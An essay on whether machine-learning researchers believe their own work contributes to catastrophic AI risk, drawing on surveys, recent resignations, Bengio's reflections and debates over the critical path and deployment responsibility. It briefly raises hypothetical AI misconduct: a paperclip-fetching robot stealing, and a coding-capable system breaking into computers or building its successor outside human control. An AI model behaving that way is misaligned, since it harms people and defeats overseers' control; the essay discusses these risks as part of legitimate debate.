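# Do machine-learning researchers think their own work is dangerous?

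## Where the question comes from and what it asks

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs get better at a task by learning from data, and nearly all current AI uses it. Many machine-learning researchers think advanced AI could end in catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of human control over the future, but most researchers continue their work. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Between 38% and 51% of them, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

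Someone who stops working on AI because of the danger is unusual enough to make headlines. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, one of the companies that train the most capable AI models. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), he did not want to contribute to what he saw as a race to build systems that people may be unable to control. The news reached the top of the *Wall Street Journal*'s homepage. In *AI Safety Is Having a Moment*, Thompson (2026) asked why people at the AI labs are building something they think could destroy the world. The same question applies to the rest of the field, including the many researchers who have never worked on a leading model.

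The dispute took its present form in March 2023 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to work out how to do the most good. Grace (2023), in *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*, had charted the answers to a survey from the year before, in which the median researcher put a 5% chance on an "extremely bad" long-run outcome. One commenter found this appalling: almost all machine-learning researchers seem to understand "We might be the baddies", the commenter wrote, and yet they go on. Someone then suggested offering researchers help to leave the field. Another commenter thought the offer would backfire, because most researchers do not believe that their own work is dangerous or leads towards anything dangerous, and most of them are right. Plenty of machine learning, on this view, lies off the critical path to dangerous AI. (A critical path is the chain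 of steps in which a delay to any one delays the final result.)

The "baddies" line comes from a sketch by the British comedians David Mitchell and Robert Webb. British Comedy Guide's *That Mitchell And Webb Look* places it in the first episode of their television series, which began on BBC Two in 2006. One of two officers in Nazi uniform has noticed the skulls on their caps. "Hans," he asks, "are we the baddies?" Hans can answer without knowing what either man has done in the war, because he can judge their army by the skulls and he belongs to it. Anyone who applies the line to researchers also judges them by what they belong to. The commenter who talked about the critical path was judging them by what their work does, so the two were partly arguing about different things.

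### What the survey question measured

AI Impacts (2023), Grace's research group, published the full question with its own copy of the post. Respondents had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, will exist at some point. They then divided 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

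The question doesn't mention anyone's research. To get from an answer of 5% to "we might be the baddies", a reader has to assume that today's AI research brings such machines closer or makes them more dangerous, and that the respondent's own research is part of this. A researcher can accept one of these claims and reject the other, so it helps to distinguish two beliefs. A field-level judgement is a researcher's belief about the risks of AI research as a whole, and an own-work judgement is their belief about the risks of their own research.

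The 2022 question comes much closer to measuring the field-level judgement than the own-work judgement, though strictly it measures neither. Machines of that kind would presumably come out of AI research, so it is fair to read the answers, with some caution, as judgements about the field. They are very weak evidence of what respondents think about their own work, because someone who expects disaster from a handful of companies could give the same five numbers as someone who expects it from their own laboratory.

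### Who the researchers are

The field includes at least three groups. Academic researchers, including doctoral students, work at universities and publish most of their work. Applied researchers in industry fit existing methods to a product, such as a fraud filter or the software in a hospital scanner. Staff of frontier laboratories work for the companies that train the most capable models. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study of 25 researchers, defines a frontier company by the capabilities of its large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots. It uses "frontier lab" as a synonym because the companies often call themselves that.

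Universities seem to have the largest group of AI researchers. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) identified 165,226 authors from a set of AI papers dated 2020 to early 2024, and invited a random selection of them to take a survey. Of the 4,260 people whose answers they analysed, 77% worked in universities or research organisations and 23% in industry or government. Industry's true share may well be higher, because the team found people through public papers and companies do not publish everything. The list also included scientists from other disciplines who use AI as a tool and social scientists who study it, so some "AI researchers" in the surveys do not build AI.

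The commenter who wrote the "baddies" line said the argument was really about a few thousand researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and a handful of other companies, a much smaller group than "almost all" of the field. Employees of those companies are often worried themselves. In July 2026, 1,171 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. The signatories, who include Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, see a real risk that AI capabilities will outpace people's ability to understand or control them.

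### Three meanings of "my work is risky"

Suppose a doctoral student works on medical image segmentation, the task of marking which parts of a scan belong to which organ or tumour. Her program outlines liver tumours more accurately than earlier programs and learns from fewer scans labelled by a radiologist. She publishes the code. Whether her work is risky depends on which of three things the question means.

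The question may be about misuse. A program that outlines tumours can, after some retraining, outline people or vehicles in drone footage. The possibility that someone will deliberately use harmless work to do harm is usually called dual use. The student might think it quite likely that somebody will try, because retraining published code is routine. She might also think it would make little difference, if the people she has in mind already have better tools. It is hard to see how this kind of misuse would lead to human extinction.

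The question may instead be whether her work speeds up the development of dangerous systems, which can happen without anyone intending harm. Suppose her method for saving on labelled scans also saves on every other kind of training data, and a frontier laboratory uses it to train its next model more cheaply. If that model is a step towards a dangerous one, the danger arrives sooner. How plausible this is depends on the method. Almost nothing would carry over to a chatbot if the method relies on livers having a typical shape and position, but a lot might if it is a better way of training neural networks in general.

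The labels "capabilities research" and "alignment research" only partly separate dangerous work from safe work. Capabilities research makes AI systems able to do more, or to do it more cheaply. By that definition the student does capabilities research, and so does nearly everyone who improves a fraud filter. The definition doesn't specify which capabilities matter, though people who worry about catastrophe sometimes use the term as if it meant dangerous research. Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers and users intend, and it may often be the safe alternative. But as a commenter under Grace's post pointed out, a company also needs some alignment to have a product worth selling, since nobody wants a chatbot that misleads its users. Alignment research can therefore speed up the development of more capable models, even when the researchers only want to make those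 models safer.

Finally, the question may be about whether she belongs to an enterprise that endangers others. What she produces matters less here. She may review papers for the same conferences as frontier staff, and teach undergraduates who go on to join them. Even if she were certain that nobody would misuse her code and that no frontier laboratory would use her method, she could still feel that she helps to keep a dangerous enterprise going. Or she could deny that there is a single enterprise. Medical imaging and frontier training share some mathematics and some conferences, but she might say that this no more makes them one enterprise than a shared language would. The student has no sign as clear as the skull on Hans's cap, and part of the disagreement is about where the enterprise ends.

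At a frontier laboratory, the answers differ in other ways. Coxon objected to both acceleration and membership, accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly backed him and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, Axios reported. Hubinger also wrote that he believes Anthropic is trying its best. Someone in his position can hold that the field is extremely dangerous and that their own research makes it less so, but the question of membership remains open because they work for one of the companies in the race.

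### Why a risky field can be full of safe work

A researcher can rate the danger of the field as high and the danger of their own work as low without contradiction or bad faith. A small example with invented numbers shows this.

Suppose the field consists of 1,000 projects with one researcher each, and that together they carry a 10% chance of catastrophe. Ten projects that train frontier models add one percentage point each, and the other 990, including the student's, add nothing. (Real risks would not add up so neatly, but this does not affect the point.) Those 990 researchers would be right to put the field's risk at 10% and their own at zero, but an outsider who saw only their answers might well think 99% of the field was in denial.

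Now suppose that the ten also call their own work safe. Each of them can still be consistent by believing that the danger comes from someone else's project. But if the field is risky because of what some of the ten are doing, those people are wrong about their own work. We cannot tell from the survey answers alone who they are.

The example also assumes that researchers know in advance which ten projects will matter, and they may not. If nobody knows, each researcher has a 1 in 100 chance of running one of them, and should put the expected risk from their own work at 0.01%, or one in ten thousand. Multiplying that by 1,000 researchers gives the field's 10%, so the student's judgement of her own work is still consistent with her judgement of the field, though a thousand times lower. It is less clear whether she can call her work safe. If the catastrophe is extinction, with some eight billion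 people alive, a one-in-ten-thousand chance amounts to an average of 800,000 deaths, a risk that no one would accept from a new drug for liver cancer. The answer depends largely on whether researchers like her can tell that their work is harmless, or only that it is unlikely to matter.

The same reasoning applies to what researchers want done about AI. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. All 990 researchers on the harmless projects could agree without changing their own work, because they would be asking the other ten to slow down or stop.

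People who have considered the gap between the two judgements mostly take one of three positions. Some hold that researchers are doing wrong and partly know it, and that those who see the danger in everyone else's work have motives for not seeing it in their own. Others hold that most research has no bearing on dangerous systems, so most researchers who think their own work is safe are correct. A third group accepts that their own work may well be dangerous but thinks it can be right to continue, for instance because someone who cares less about safety would otherwise take their place.

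## The case that the field is doing wrong

The commenter who wrote the "baddies" line apologised for the tone, but the comment contains a serious argument. In its strongest form it runs like this:

1. Many AI researchers believe that AI research has a real chance of ending in catastrophe.
2. The catastrophe would fall on everyone, and almost nobody outside the field has agreed to the risk.
3. Imposing such a risk on people who have not agreed to it is wrong without a very good justification, and curiosity, pay and status are nowhere near good enough.
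4. A researcher who helps to advance AI helps to impose the risk.
5. So researchers who believe that AI research could end in catastrophe should stop, or at least reconsider, unless they have a better justification.

The conclusion applies only to researchers who believe advanced AI is dangerous. A researcher who thinks it will be harmless may be mistaken, but is not acting against their own beliefs. The commenter accused the industry as a whole, describing its "consensual prediction" as a fair chance of extinction, and someone else in the thread objected that Grace's charts show no consensus. The narrower argument accuses fewer people, but they will find it harder to answer because the estimate of the risk is their own.

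### Belief, consent and justification

Surveys are no longer the only evidence that researchers believe in the danger. After Coxon resigned, Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on supervising AI systems, wrote that AI developers think their technology could cause human extinction, possibly within a few years, and that senior employees tend to be the most worried. Coxon wrote that executives tone down for the press what they say in private. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quoted both men and also reported the critics' explanation that the companies exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and to attract regulation that would protect them from competitors. Novara Media's *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’* reported that Alex Turner, who left Google DeepMind in June 2026 over similar concerns, also said that many AI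 researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone. Coxon and Turner have no obvious reason to advertise companies they have just left. Hype does not easily explain the survey answers either, since researchers who fill in a questionnaire are not selling anything.

Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, made the point about consent when he said that governments were letting private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth" (Fortune, 2026). His complaint was about governments, and a researcher might answer that elected governments know about the work and allow it, which is about as close to public consent as any technology gets. Russell would presumably reply that the governments have failed in their duty, so their permission counts for little.

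Russell has also compared the risk from AI with risks that societies accept. The New World reports his view that people tolerate a one-in-a-million chance of a nuclear meltdown each year and might tolerate a one-in-100-million chance of extinction from AI. Some chief executives put the chance of extinction nearer to one in ten, which is roughly ten million times his limit. Even a 1% chance would be a million times his limit, so the argument does not depend on anyone's exact estimate.

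The 2023 commenter guessed that researchers carry on out of curiosity, hubris, or a wish for money and status. Another commenter added inertia, since changing fields is hard. These motives might explain why people stay, but they would not justify endangering strangers. David Krueger (2023) illustrated the danger of private motives in *Facing AI extinction*, an essay for *New Scientist*. Many people, he wrote, might switch on a system that had a 99% chance of making them phenomenally rich and powerful and a 1% chance of killing everyone. Whoever did so would get nearly all of the gain from a risk imposed on everyone.

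Researchers can offer better justifications than these. One is that AI will do enormous good. Another is that someone worse will build it if they do not. The commenter rejected the second because American companies were far ahead of everyone else in early 2023. Anyone who uses that reply today has to show that these companies are still far ahead.

### Who built the dangerous part?

Most of the argument in the thread was about the fourth step, from advancing AI to imposing the risk. When told that most machine learning is off the critical path, the commenter compared researchers with scientists in the nuclear weapons programmes of the Cold War. A missile engineer could say that at least he didn't work on the guidance systems, a guidance engineer that he didn't work on the warheads, and the person who simulated the explosions that he never loaded any uranium. They would all be telling the truth,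 but together they would have built a nuclear missile. The commenter thought clever people were especially good at telling themselves such stories.

The comparison fits some researchers much better than others. Cal Newport, a technology writer, reacted to the Anthropic statements in September 2026 by saying that the company's own staff claim to be building what they believe is a weapon of mass destruction. The resemblance is fairly close for someone who trains frontier models. But a missile engineer has a design that shows where his part fits, and he knows what the finished missile is for, while the doctoral student who outlines liver tumours has no such design. The commenter replied that nobody knows which machine-learning work is on the critical path, and that perhaps most of it is. That worry is reasonable, but it also weakens the comparison, because the weapons scientists did know which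 work was. Another commenter thought all of aeronautical engineering would be a fairer match.

Testimony from real weapons work differs from the commenter's imagined version. The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, because he feared that Germany would get the bomb first. He left at the end of 1944, when it was clear that Germany had given up. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalled asking others with the same motive why they stayed. Most often they told him they were curious whether the calculations would prove right, and wanted to leave any debate until after the first test. Some put it off until the war with Japan was over, because they thought the bomb would save American lives. Others agreed that the project should stop but feared for their careers. Rotblat counted all of these as a minority with a social conscience, and thought most scientists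 were content to let other people decide how their work would be used.

Rotblat was writing some forty years later, as the man who had left, so he may not have been entirely fair to the scientists who stayed. But he doesn't say that any of them stayed because they thought their own work was harmless. In his account, they postponed the moral question or left it to someone else. If AI researchers are like them, asking whether they think their own work is dangerous may miss the problem, because a person can admit that it is and still leave the decision to others.

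When many people each contribute a little to a harm, ethicists call this the problem of many hands. The political theorist Dennis Thompson used the phrase in the title of a 1980 article about public officials, and The Alan Turing Institute has drawn on the idea in guidance about large research networks. Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers and Sjoerd Zwart, in a passage quoted by Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, define it as a situation where it is reasonable to hold a group, but not any one member, responsible for an outcome.

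Suppose 100 AI laboratories each publish one small improvement in training, and any 60 of these improvements are enough to build a dangerous model. If one laboratory stops, 99 improvements remain and the danger is the same, so each laboratory can truthfully say that its own work makes no difference. But if 41 of them stopped, only 59 improvements would be left, and nobody could build the model.

The accusers often appeal to this kind of case, but on the strict definition it helps the researchers. If it is unreasonable to hold any individual responsible, then no individual researcher has done wrong. The accusers have to show that people in such groups are responsible but don't feel it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* describes a long-running dispute among philosophers over whether a group's responsibility can pass to its members at all.

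The accusers get some support from Aristotle, who held, according to Oxford University Press' *The problem of many hands*, that we are responsible for what we do voluntarily and with awareness of what we are doing. A junior engineer on a large project may honestly not know what the parts add up to. A researcher who gives a 10% chance of catastrophe from AI can't say that about the field, though she can still say she doesn't know whether her own work contributes. To blame her, the accusers would have to argue that someone who thinks the field is so dangerous has a duty to find out, and that not having checked is a poor excuse when the harm is extinction. This argument seems right to me as far as it goes, but it gives her a much stronger reason to reconsider her work than to stop it.

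### What insiders say about their own blindness

Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for helping to found modern machine learning, has said he failed to see the danger in his own research. In an August 2023 essay, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he wrote that for most of his career, which began in 1986, he did not think about dual use because his results seemed so far from human abilities. Then he read a draft of Russell's 2019 book, which argues that people could lose control of superhuman AI. He understood the argument but did not take in what it meant for his own career. He thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away, and he went on feeling good about his work, "somehow looking the other way".

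When ChatGPT came out in late 2022, he first looked for its mistakes. Within a month or two, he was so impressed that he cut his estimate of the time to human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. He had also spent more than two years on a new training method that he thought might supply the deliberate reasoning AI still lacked. So within a few months, he had changed his mind about both the field and his own work.

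His explanation is that most people want to see themselves as good, and get the energy to work from that belief. The thought that their work may be greatly destructive is painful, so they push it away or look for reassuring arguments. He has since become blunter. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (2026), he said that he had been "hiding behind the belief" that the danger was far off, and that he wanted to feel good about his work and was not doing it for money. He said it took love for his children to change his mind, because reason alone is usually too weak to overcome such a feeling. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *AI Pioneer Admits* (2026), he told Bloomberg in June 2026 that he should have seen earlier where the field was heading.

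This is good evidence for the accusers in one respect. Bengio had read the warnings and felt fine about his work, which included research on attention, a way for a network to pick out the relevant parts of its input. That research led to the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. But a simpler explanation for much of the story is that he thought the danger was remote and changed his mind when he saw new evidence. Wanting to feel good may well have delayed him, though it is hard to judge by how much from his memories alone, which have become harsher over three years.

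Krueger, a former student of Bengio's who had tried to interest him in these risks, blames the culture of the field more than anyone's self-image. He had assumed that researchers must have good reasons not to worry about extinction, but after ten years among them he concluded that the main reasons were cultural and historical. By 2012, after several waves of hype had come to nothing, most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they matched human intelligence and were working on narrower tasks such as self-driving cars. When outsiders raised the old worry, researchers dismissed them as ignorant and the worry as science fiction, though in Krueger's experience the researchers often did not know the arguments themselves. Another obstacle was that no safe experiment can show whether an AI system would kill everyone. Bengio makes a similar point about colleagues who are used to running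 controlled experiments before they draw conclusions.

If Krueger is right, many researchers have never properly considered the argument, so they are not even partly aware that they are doing wrong. That may be negligent, but it isn't hypocritical. The accusation is about people who think the field is dangerous but exempt their own work, and neither Krueger nor Bengio quite describes such a person. Before 2023 Bengio thought the field was on a good course, and Krueger's colleagues dismissed the danger altogether.

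Coxon wrote in a post quoted by TechSpot that many people at OpenAI have "not deeply internalized" what is at stake. At Anthropic, he thinks, people understand the stakes very well but believe that nobody else will act responsibly, so they must get there first. The dispute with the Anthropic staff he describes is therefore about whether that belief justifies their work.

### Objections and the accusers' replies

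A fair objection is that researchers on the whole expect AI to do more good than harm. In the 2022 survey, they gave good outcomes an average probability of 50% and bad ones 31%. The accusers reply that a good chance of success does not replace consent, just as a surgeon may not operate on an unwilling patient because the operation will probably succeed. Bengio adds that no benefits make up for a possible catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war, and he told 80,000 Hours that even a 1% chance of everyone dying was unacceptable to him.

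Taken strictly, the surgeon comparison would forbid too much, because nobody could get the consent of eight billion people, and power stations and air travel also impose risks on bystanders. Societies limit how large such risks may be. The accusers have a stronger argument when they point to the size of the risk, as Russell does. The estimates of that risk are guesses about something that has never happened, and one commenter complained that they leave out future progress in safety. But a researcher who offers this uncertainty as a defence has to explain why not knowing the odds is a reason to go ahead.

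A researcher can believe that the field is dangerous without believing that her own project is, and the accusers have a harder time answering this point. The 2023 commenter replied that clever people are good at motivated reasoning, so outsiders have no reason to trust researchers about their own work and should listen to what they think of everyone else's. This reply has some merit, since researchers have less to lose by admitting that other people's work is dangerous, but they also know less about that work. And if a researcher's assurance that her work is harmless is worthless, we have no evidence about her work either way.

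Each side can also explain the other's views this way. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, pointed out that critics say people who worry about AI have read too much science fiction or want to believe that their safety work matters. He finds this frustrating and unpersuasive, and suspects that researchers on the other side feel the same when their own motives are questioned. Bengio agreed that people's arguments have to be answered one at a time. The accusers therefore cannot show that the student's work is dangerous by pointing to her motives for calling it safe. They would need to discuss tumour outlining itself and what her method might lead to.

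Finally, calling people "the baddies" may only make them defensive. Bengio asks both sides for humility and compassion, and warns that polarised debate makes people angrier at those they disagree with. The accusers reply that they are not mainly trying to persuade researchers. *A plea for having the courage to morally stigmatize the people working in the AGI industry* (2025) defends shame and ostracism as the way social primates have enforced cooperation for millions of years. The 2023 commenter likewise put the public's safety above researchers' feelings, and did not mind if they found stigma unfair. On this view, condemnation could work without changing any researcher's mind, by making the public more willing to support restrictions.

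That might happen, but a campaign to stigmatize the field would also affect the many researchers who may be doing harmless work. If the public cannot distinguish the student from someone who trains frontier models, she will be blamed for a danger she may have no part in. Researchers who could have been allies, including those who already want frontier development to slow down, would have good reason to resent the campaign.

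## The case that most research is harmless

A researcher can answer the accusers by denying any part in the danger. A commenter under Grace's post gave this answer, arguing that most research is off the critical path and that most researchers are right to think their work does not even contribute to "a research direction that could be dangerous".

### What a critical path is

Planners at two American companies, DuPont and Remington Rand, developed critical-path analysis in the late 1950s to schedule large projects. Suppose a company wants to train a new model. Building the data centre takes 12 months. Cleaning the training data takes four, and a separate team can do it at the same time. Training takes three months and cannot start until both teams have finished, so the model is ready after 15 months. If the data team starts six months late, it still finishes two months before the data centre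 is ready, so the model is not delayed. The data team has eight months of slack, but every month the builders lose delays the model by a month.

Cleaning the data is therefore off the critical path, which means only that a modest delay would not change the finishing date. The company still cannot train the model without it. The commenter's defence treats slack in researchers' work as proof that they do not contribute to a dangerous direction, but that is a much stronger claim, which slack does not establish.

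Slack is a good defense for a researcher accused of bringing the danger closer, because the dangerous system would arrive on the same day if she worked more slowly. It doesn't answer the charge that she takes part in a dangerous enterprise, since the data team knows what the data is for. Slack can also run out. If the data team waited a year before starting, the model would be four months late. And if the builders finished in three months instead of twelve, the data team would be the one delaying the model.

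AI research has no project plan listing the tasks that remain before AI becomes dangerous, and more than one route may lead there. People in this debate who say a piece of work is off the critical path usually use the term loosely, to mean that dangerous AI would arrive at about the same time without it.

### The car designer's wind tunnel

The commenter proposed comparing machine-learning researchers to all aeronautical engineers and some of the physicists who study fluid dynamics, rather than to Cold War weapons scientists. In the commenter's example, an anti-nuclear protester yells at an engineer for running wind-tunnel simulations to design cars, and the engineer finds this strange and unfair. The commenter granted that similar simulations might also be important for designing nuclear missiles, but still thought the protest would be unfair.

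Car designers and missile designers share a body of knowledge, but missile designers have their own simulations and don't need better car designs. The commenter's opponent replied that dual use is likely to be very common in AI, and mentioned Leonardo da Vinci, who made beautiful art and also designed siege weapons. Leonardo is an odd example, because he designed the weapons himself. A better reason to doubt the comparison with car design is that results transfer to other uses more easily in machine learning than in aerodynamics. The shape of a car body is little use on a missile, whereas a faster way of training neural networks may work on both scans and text, and anyone can copy the code. The comparison fits the doctoral student who outlines liver tumours if her method depends on facts about livers, but much less well if she has found a better way to train networks in general.

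"My work is harmless" can rest on at least four different claims, and each needs something different to be true:

- The topic has nothing to do with general capability, meaning the ability of one system to do many kinds of task. Here the results must not carry over to such systems.
- The topic is related, but the results go unused. Nobody who builds dangerous systems may adopt them, either directly or through other people's work.
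- Today's methods do not lead to dangerous systems at all. This must hold even after years of further improvement.
- Harm arises in deployment, when somebody puts a system to use, so the responsibility lies with whoever deploys it. This needs the harm to wait for deployment, and the blame to stop there.

### Unrelated and unused work

Plenty of applied research seems unrelated to general capability. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed to the systems that recommend posts on social media. These use increasingly general models, but they also need hand-written business rules and other components that can run to around a million lines of code. Improving those rules does nothing for a frontier laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor also cited what AI researchers call the bitter lesson,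 that general methods using more computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge of a subject. If so, a company training a general model has little reason to want specialized programs, such as one built around the usual shape of a liver.

A topic's name doesn't reliably show whether research is harmless. Machine translation was once a speciality with its own methods, but Narayanan and Kapoor noted that large language models have made translation programs fairly trivial to build. The research on attention that led to the transformer, the architecture behind those models, also began as an attempt to improve machine translation. A student developing a method for studying livers should therefore ask whether it would also work on other problems.

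The claim that most related work goes unused also has some support. According to the same essay, the number of machine-learning papers was doubling in less than two years, but it was unclear how much progress this brought. Researchers herd around popular ideas, and the transformer had dominated for most of a decade despite its well-known limitations. Narayanan and Kapoor cited Johan Chu and James Evans, who analyzed more than a billion citations in 241 subjects and found that it is harder for new ideas to break through in fields that publish more papers.

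This evidence concerns ideas that would replace the established ones. A small improvement to the transformer does not have to replace anything, and a laboratory could adopt it within weeks. A paper can also help people who never use its method, for instance by showing them that an approach fails. How much research the frontier laboratories use is an empirical question, but even a very low figure would be an awkward comfort to researchers, who want their work to be used. The student publishes her code because she hopes that people will use it, and if her work is safe only because nobody will, doing her job better makes it less safe.

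### Are today's methods a dead end?

A bolder defence holds that current methods will never produce a dangerous system, so even the work at frontier laboratories is harmless. It draws on the views of Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who helped to invent the networks behind modern image recognition. Dina (2026) reported in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that LeCun considers large language models a dead end and left Meta to develop "world models" at his own company, AMI. These systems are meant to learn how the physical world works and predict how actions will change it.

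LeCun supports his view with a calculation, which the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026). A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, which are pieces of text about a word long that take up three bytes each. This is nearly all the public text on the internet, and it comes to 60 to 90 terabytes, which LeCun rounds up to 100. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds, and the optic nerve carries about two megabytes a second, so the child has taken in roughly 115 terabytes through the eyes alone. LeCun concludes that training only on text can never produce human-level AI.

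The arithmetic is right, but it does not seem to support so strong a conclusion. People born blind grow up intelligent without any of those terabytes of visual data. Companies also now train frontier models on images and by trial and error, so a limit on learning from text alone might not apply to them.

Many researchers share some of LeCun's doubts. AAAI, a scientific society for AI researchers, surveyed 475 people for a report on the future of the field (AAAI 2025). According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% of them thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with the full range of human abilities. The sample leaned towards universities, with 67% of respondents from academia and 19% from companies, according to *Teun van der Weij's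 Shortform*.

This figure helps the defence less than it seems to. Somebody who thinks that scaling, which means using more computing power and data, will not be enough presumably thinks AGI needs new ideas, and new ideas come from research. That would make researchers' work more likely to be necessary for AGI. Many do expect AGI to arrive. In the mid-2024 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed.

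The advances of 2025 and 2026 have further weakened the dead-end defence. AAAI published its report in March 2025, before most of them. LeCun now grants that language models excel at programming and mathematics. In a speech in Seoul, which IT之家 covered in *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), he attributed this to the predictable sequences in such tasks. He contrasted them with driving, which a teenager learns in a few hours but no car can yet do by itself everywhere. But a system that is superb at programming might break into other computers, or help to build a more capable successor, without understanding the physical world. Defenders now have to show that the remaining gaps keep these systems from being dangerous, which is harder than showing that the systems differ from people.

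In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give some evidence of an important gap in AI capabilities. They see rapid progress on tasks where success is easy to verify, and a "growing chasm" between those and open-ended tasks. When they had frontier AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. But they also expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and plan to repeat the test with better models. A rejection in 2026 is weak evidence of what the same line of methods will produce over the rest of a doctoral student's career. Current methods may still stop short of anything catastrophic, but researchers have less reason to count on that than they did in early 2025.

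The argument that research is harmless because it leads to a dead end also cannot cover the whole field. If LeCun is right that world models, not language models, are the way to human-level AI, the argument applies to people who build language models but not to those who build world models, including him. He may have other grounds for thinking his own work is safe.

### Leaving it to whoever deploys the system

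Narayanan and Kapoor make the most developed case for focusing on deployment. They call AI a "normal technology", like electricity or the internet, meaning that its effects may be enormous but people remain in control of it. In their account, somebody invents a method, somebody else turns it into a product, and organisations then decide whether to adopt the product and change how they work. The later stages are slow wherever mistakes could do serious harm. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could not safely let them gather road experience any faster. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore see benefits and risks as "arising primarily from AI deployment rather than from development", and conclude that how fast methods improve is not directly relevant to AI's impact.

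They apply this to misuse with the example of phishing, in which criminals trick people into giving away passwords. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the email is for marketing or fraud. The harm comes from how the criminal combines many innocent steps, so the main defences should be measures such as email filters and safer browsers. They make a similar argument about AI that acts against its users' intentions. A robot told to fetch paperclips quickly might steal them, but its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with an important decision.

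If this is right, a researcher who invents a method is far removed from any harm. But the essay gives "deployers and developers" the primary responsibility for preventing accidents, and a frontier laboratory is usually both. The student who publishes a segmentation method is arguably neither, so the argument may excuse her while leaving the laboratories responsible.

Narayanan and Kapoor's reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, is closer to what defenders want. They object that restrictions on releasing models burden companies that are "not directly responsible for the harms in question". They also concede that slow adoption gives society time to deal with careless users but much less time to deal with malicious ones, because an attacker does not have to wait for organisations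 to adopt anything. They rely on resilience against malicious users, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover, and admit that governments have so far done little to build it.

Their November 2026 restatement with Rishi Bommasani keeps the main idea, that human and organisational change will limit the pace of AI's effects more than capabilities will. But the three also say they take recursive self-improvement seriously, meaning AI that automates AI research, and want to measure progress towards it as an early warning of AI's effects. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier claim that progress in methods does not directly affect impact. A laboratory that uses its own model to develop the next one has deployed that model without selling it to anybody, so few of the outside checks on adoption would apply.

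Researchers seem divided about who is responsible for AI's effects. Nearly a quarter of the worries that O'Donovan and colleagues collected were about what users do with AI, such as using it maliciously or trusting it blindly. The team saw some evidence of a "division of moral labour", in which scientists are responsible for research and society for its uses. Yet two thirds of the same respondents would hold those who "create AI systems" accountable for what the systems do in use. Some may have been thinking of companies rather than themselves, since "create AI systems" does not obviously describe writing a paper about training methods.

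Critics of the division think it lets engineers off too easily. An article in Lawfare argues that a focus on the technology allows AI engineers to dissociate themselves from the harms they impose, and that courts should allow negligence claims against AI developers. It cites a Californian bill that would require developers to take reasonable care not to produce a model with an unreasonable risk of "causing or materially enabling" critical harm. The word "enabling" matters because one person can be at fault for enabling what another does, so a developer may still share the blame when a deployer is guilty.

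Deployers also cannot take responsibility for every kind of risk. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* recommends that they assess the risks of particular uses, not systemic risks. A hospital can check whether the student's program misses tumours in its own patients, but not whether her method will help a frontier laboratory train a dangerous model sooner. The hospital also has no reason to think this is its job, so nobody will ask the question if the student leaves it to deployers.

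### Can anyone tell in advance?

The accusers' main objection is that nobody knows which work is on the critical path. This applies especially to claims that a piece of work is unrelated or will go unused, and the field's history lends it some support. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that AI researchers sidelined neural networks for decades, and every frontier model today is a neural network. For much of that time, someone working on them could have called the work irrelevant to powerful AI, and most experts would have agreed.

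Defenders can reply that researchers can know something about the odds even if they can't tell exactly which work will matter. An insurer cannot say which house will burn down, but still charges more to cover one with a thatched roof. Most people in the field would surely agree that a faster way to train large networks is more likely to end up in a frontier model than a study of liver shapes is.

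Even rough sorting of this kind can make a large difference. In the earlier example, ten of 1,000 projects each add one percentage point to the risk of catastrophe. If nobody can tell which ten, every researcher has a 1 in 100 chance of running one of them. If experts can pick out 100 projects that look close to the frontier, and nine of the dangerous ten are among them, only one dangerous project is left among the 900 that look remote. A researcher in the remote group then has a 1 in 900 chance of running it, and her expected contribution to the risk falls from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 90,000.

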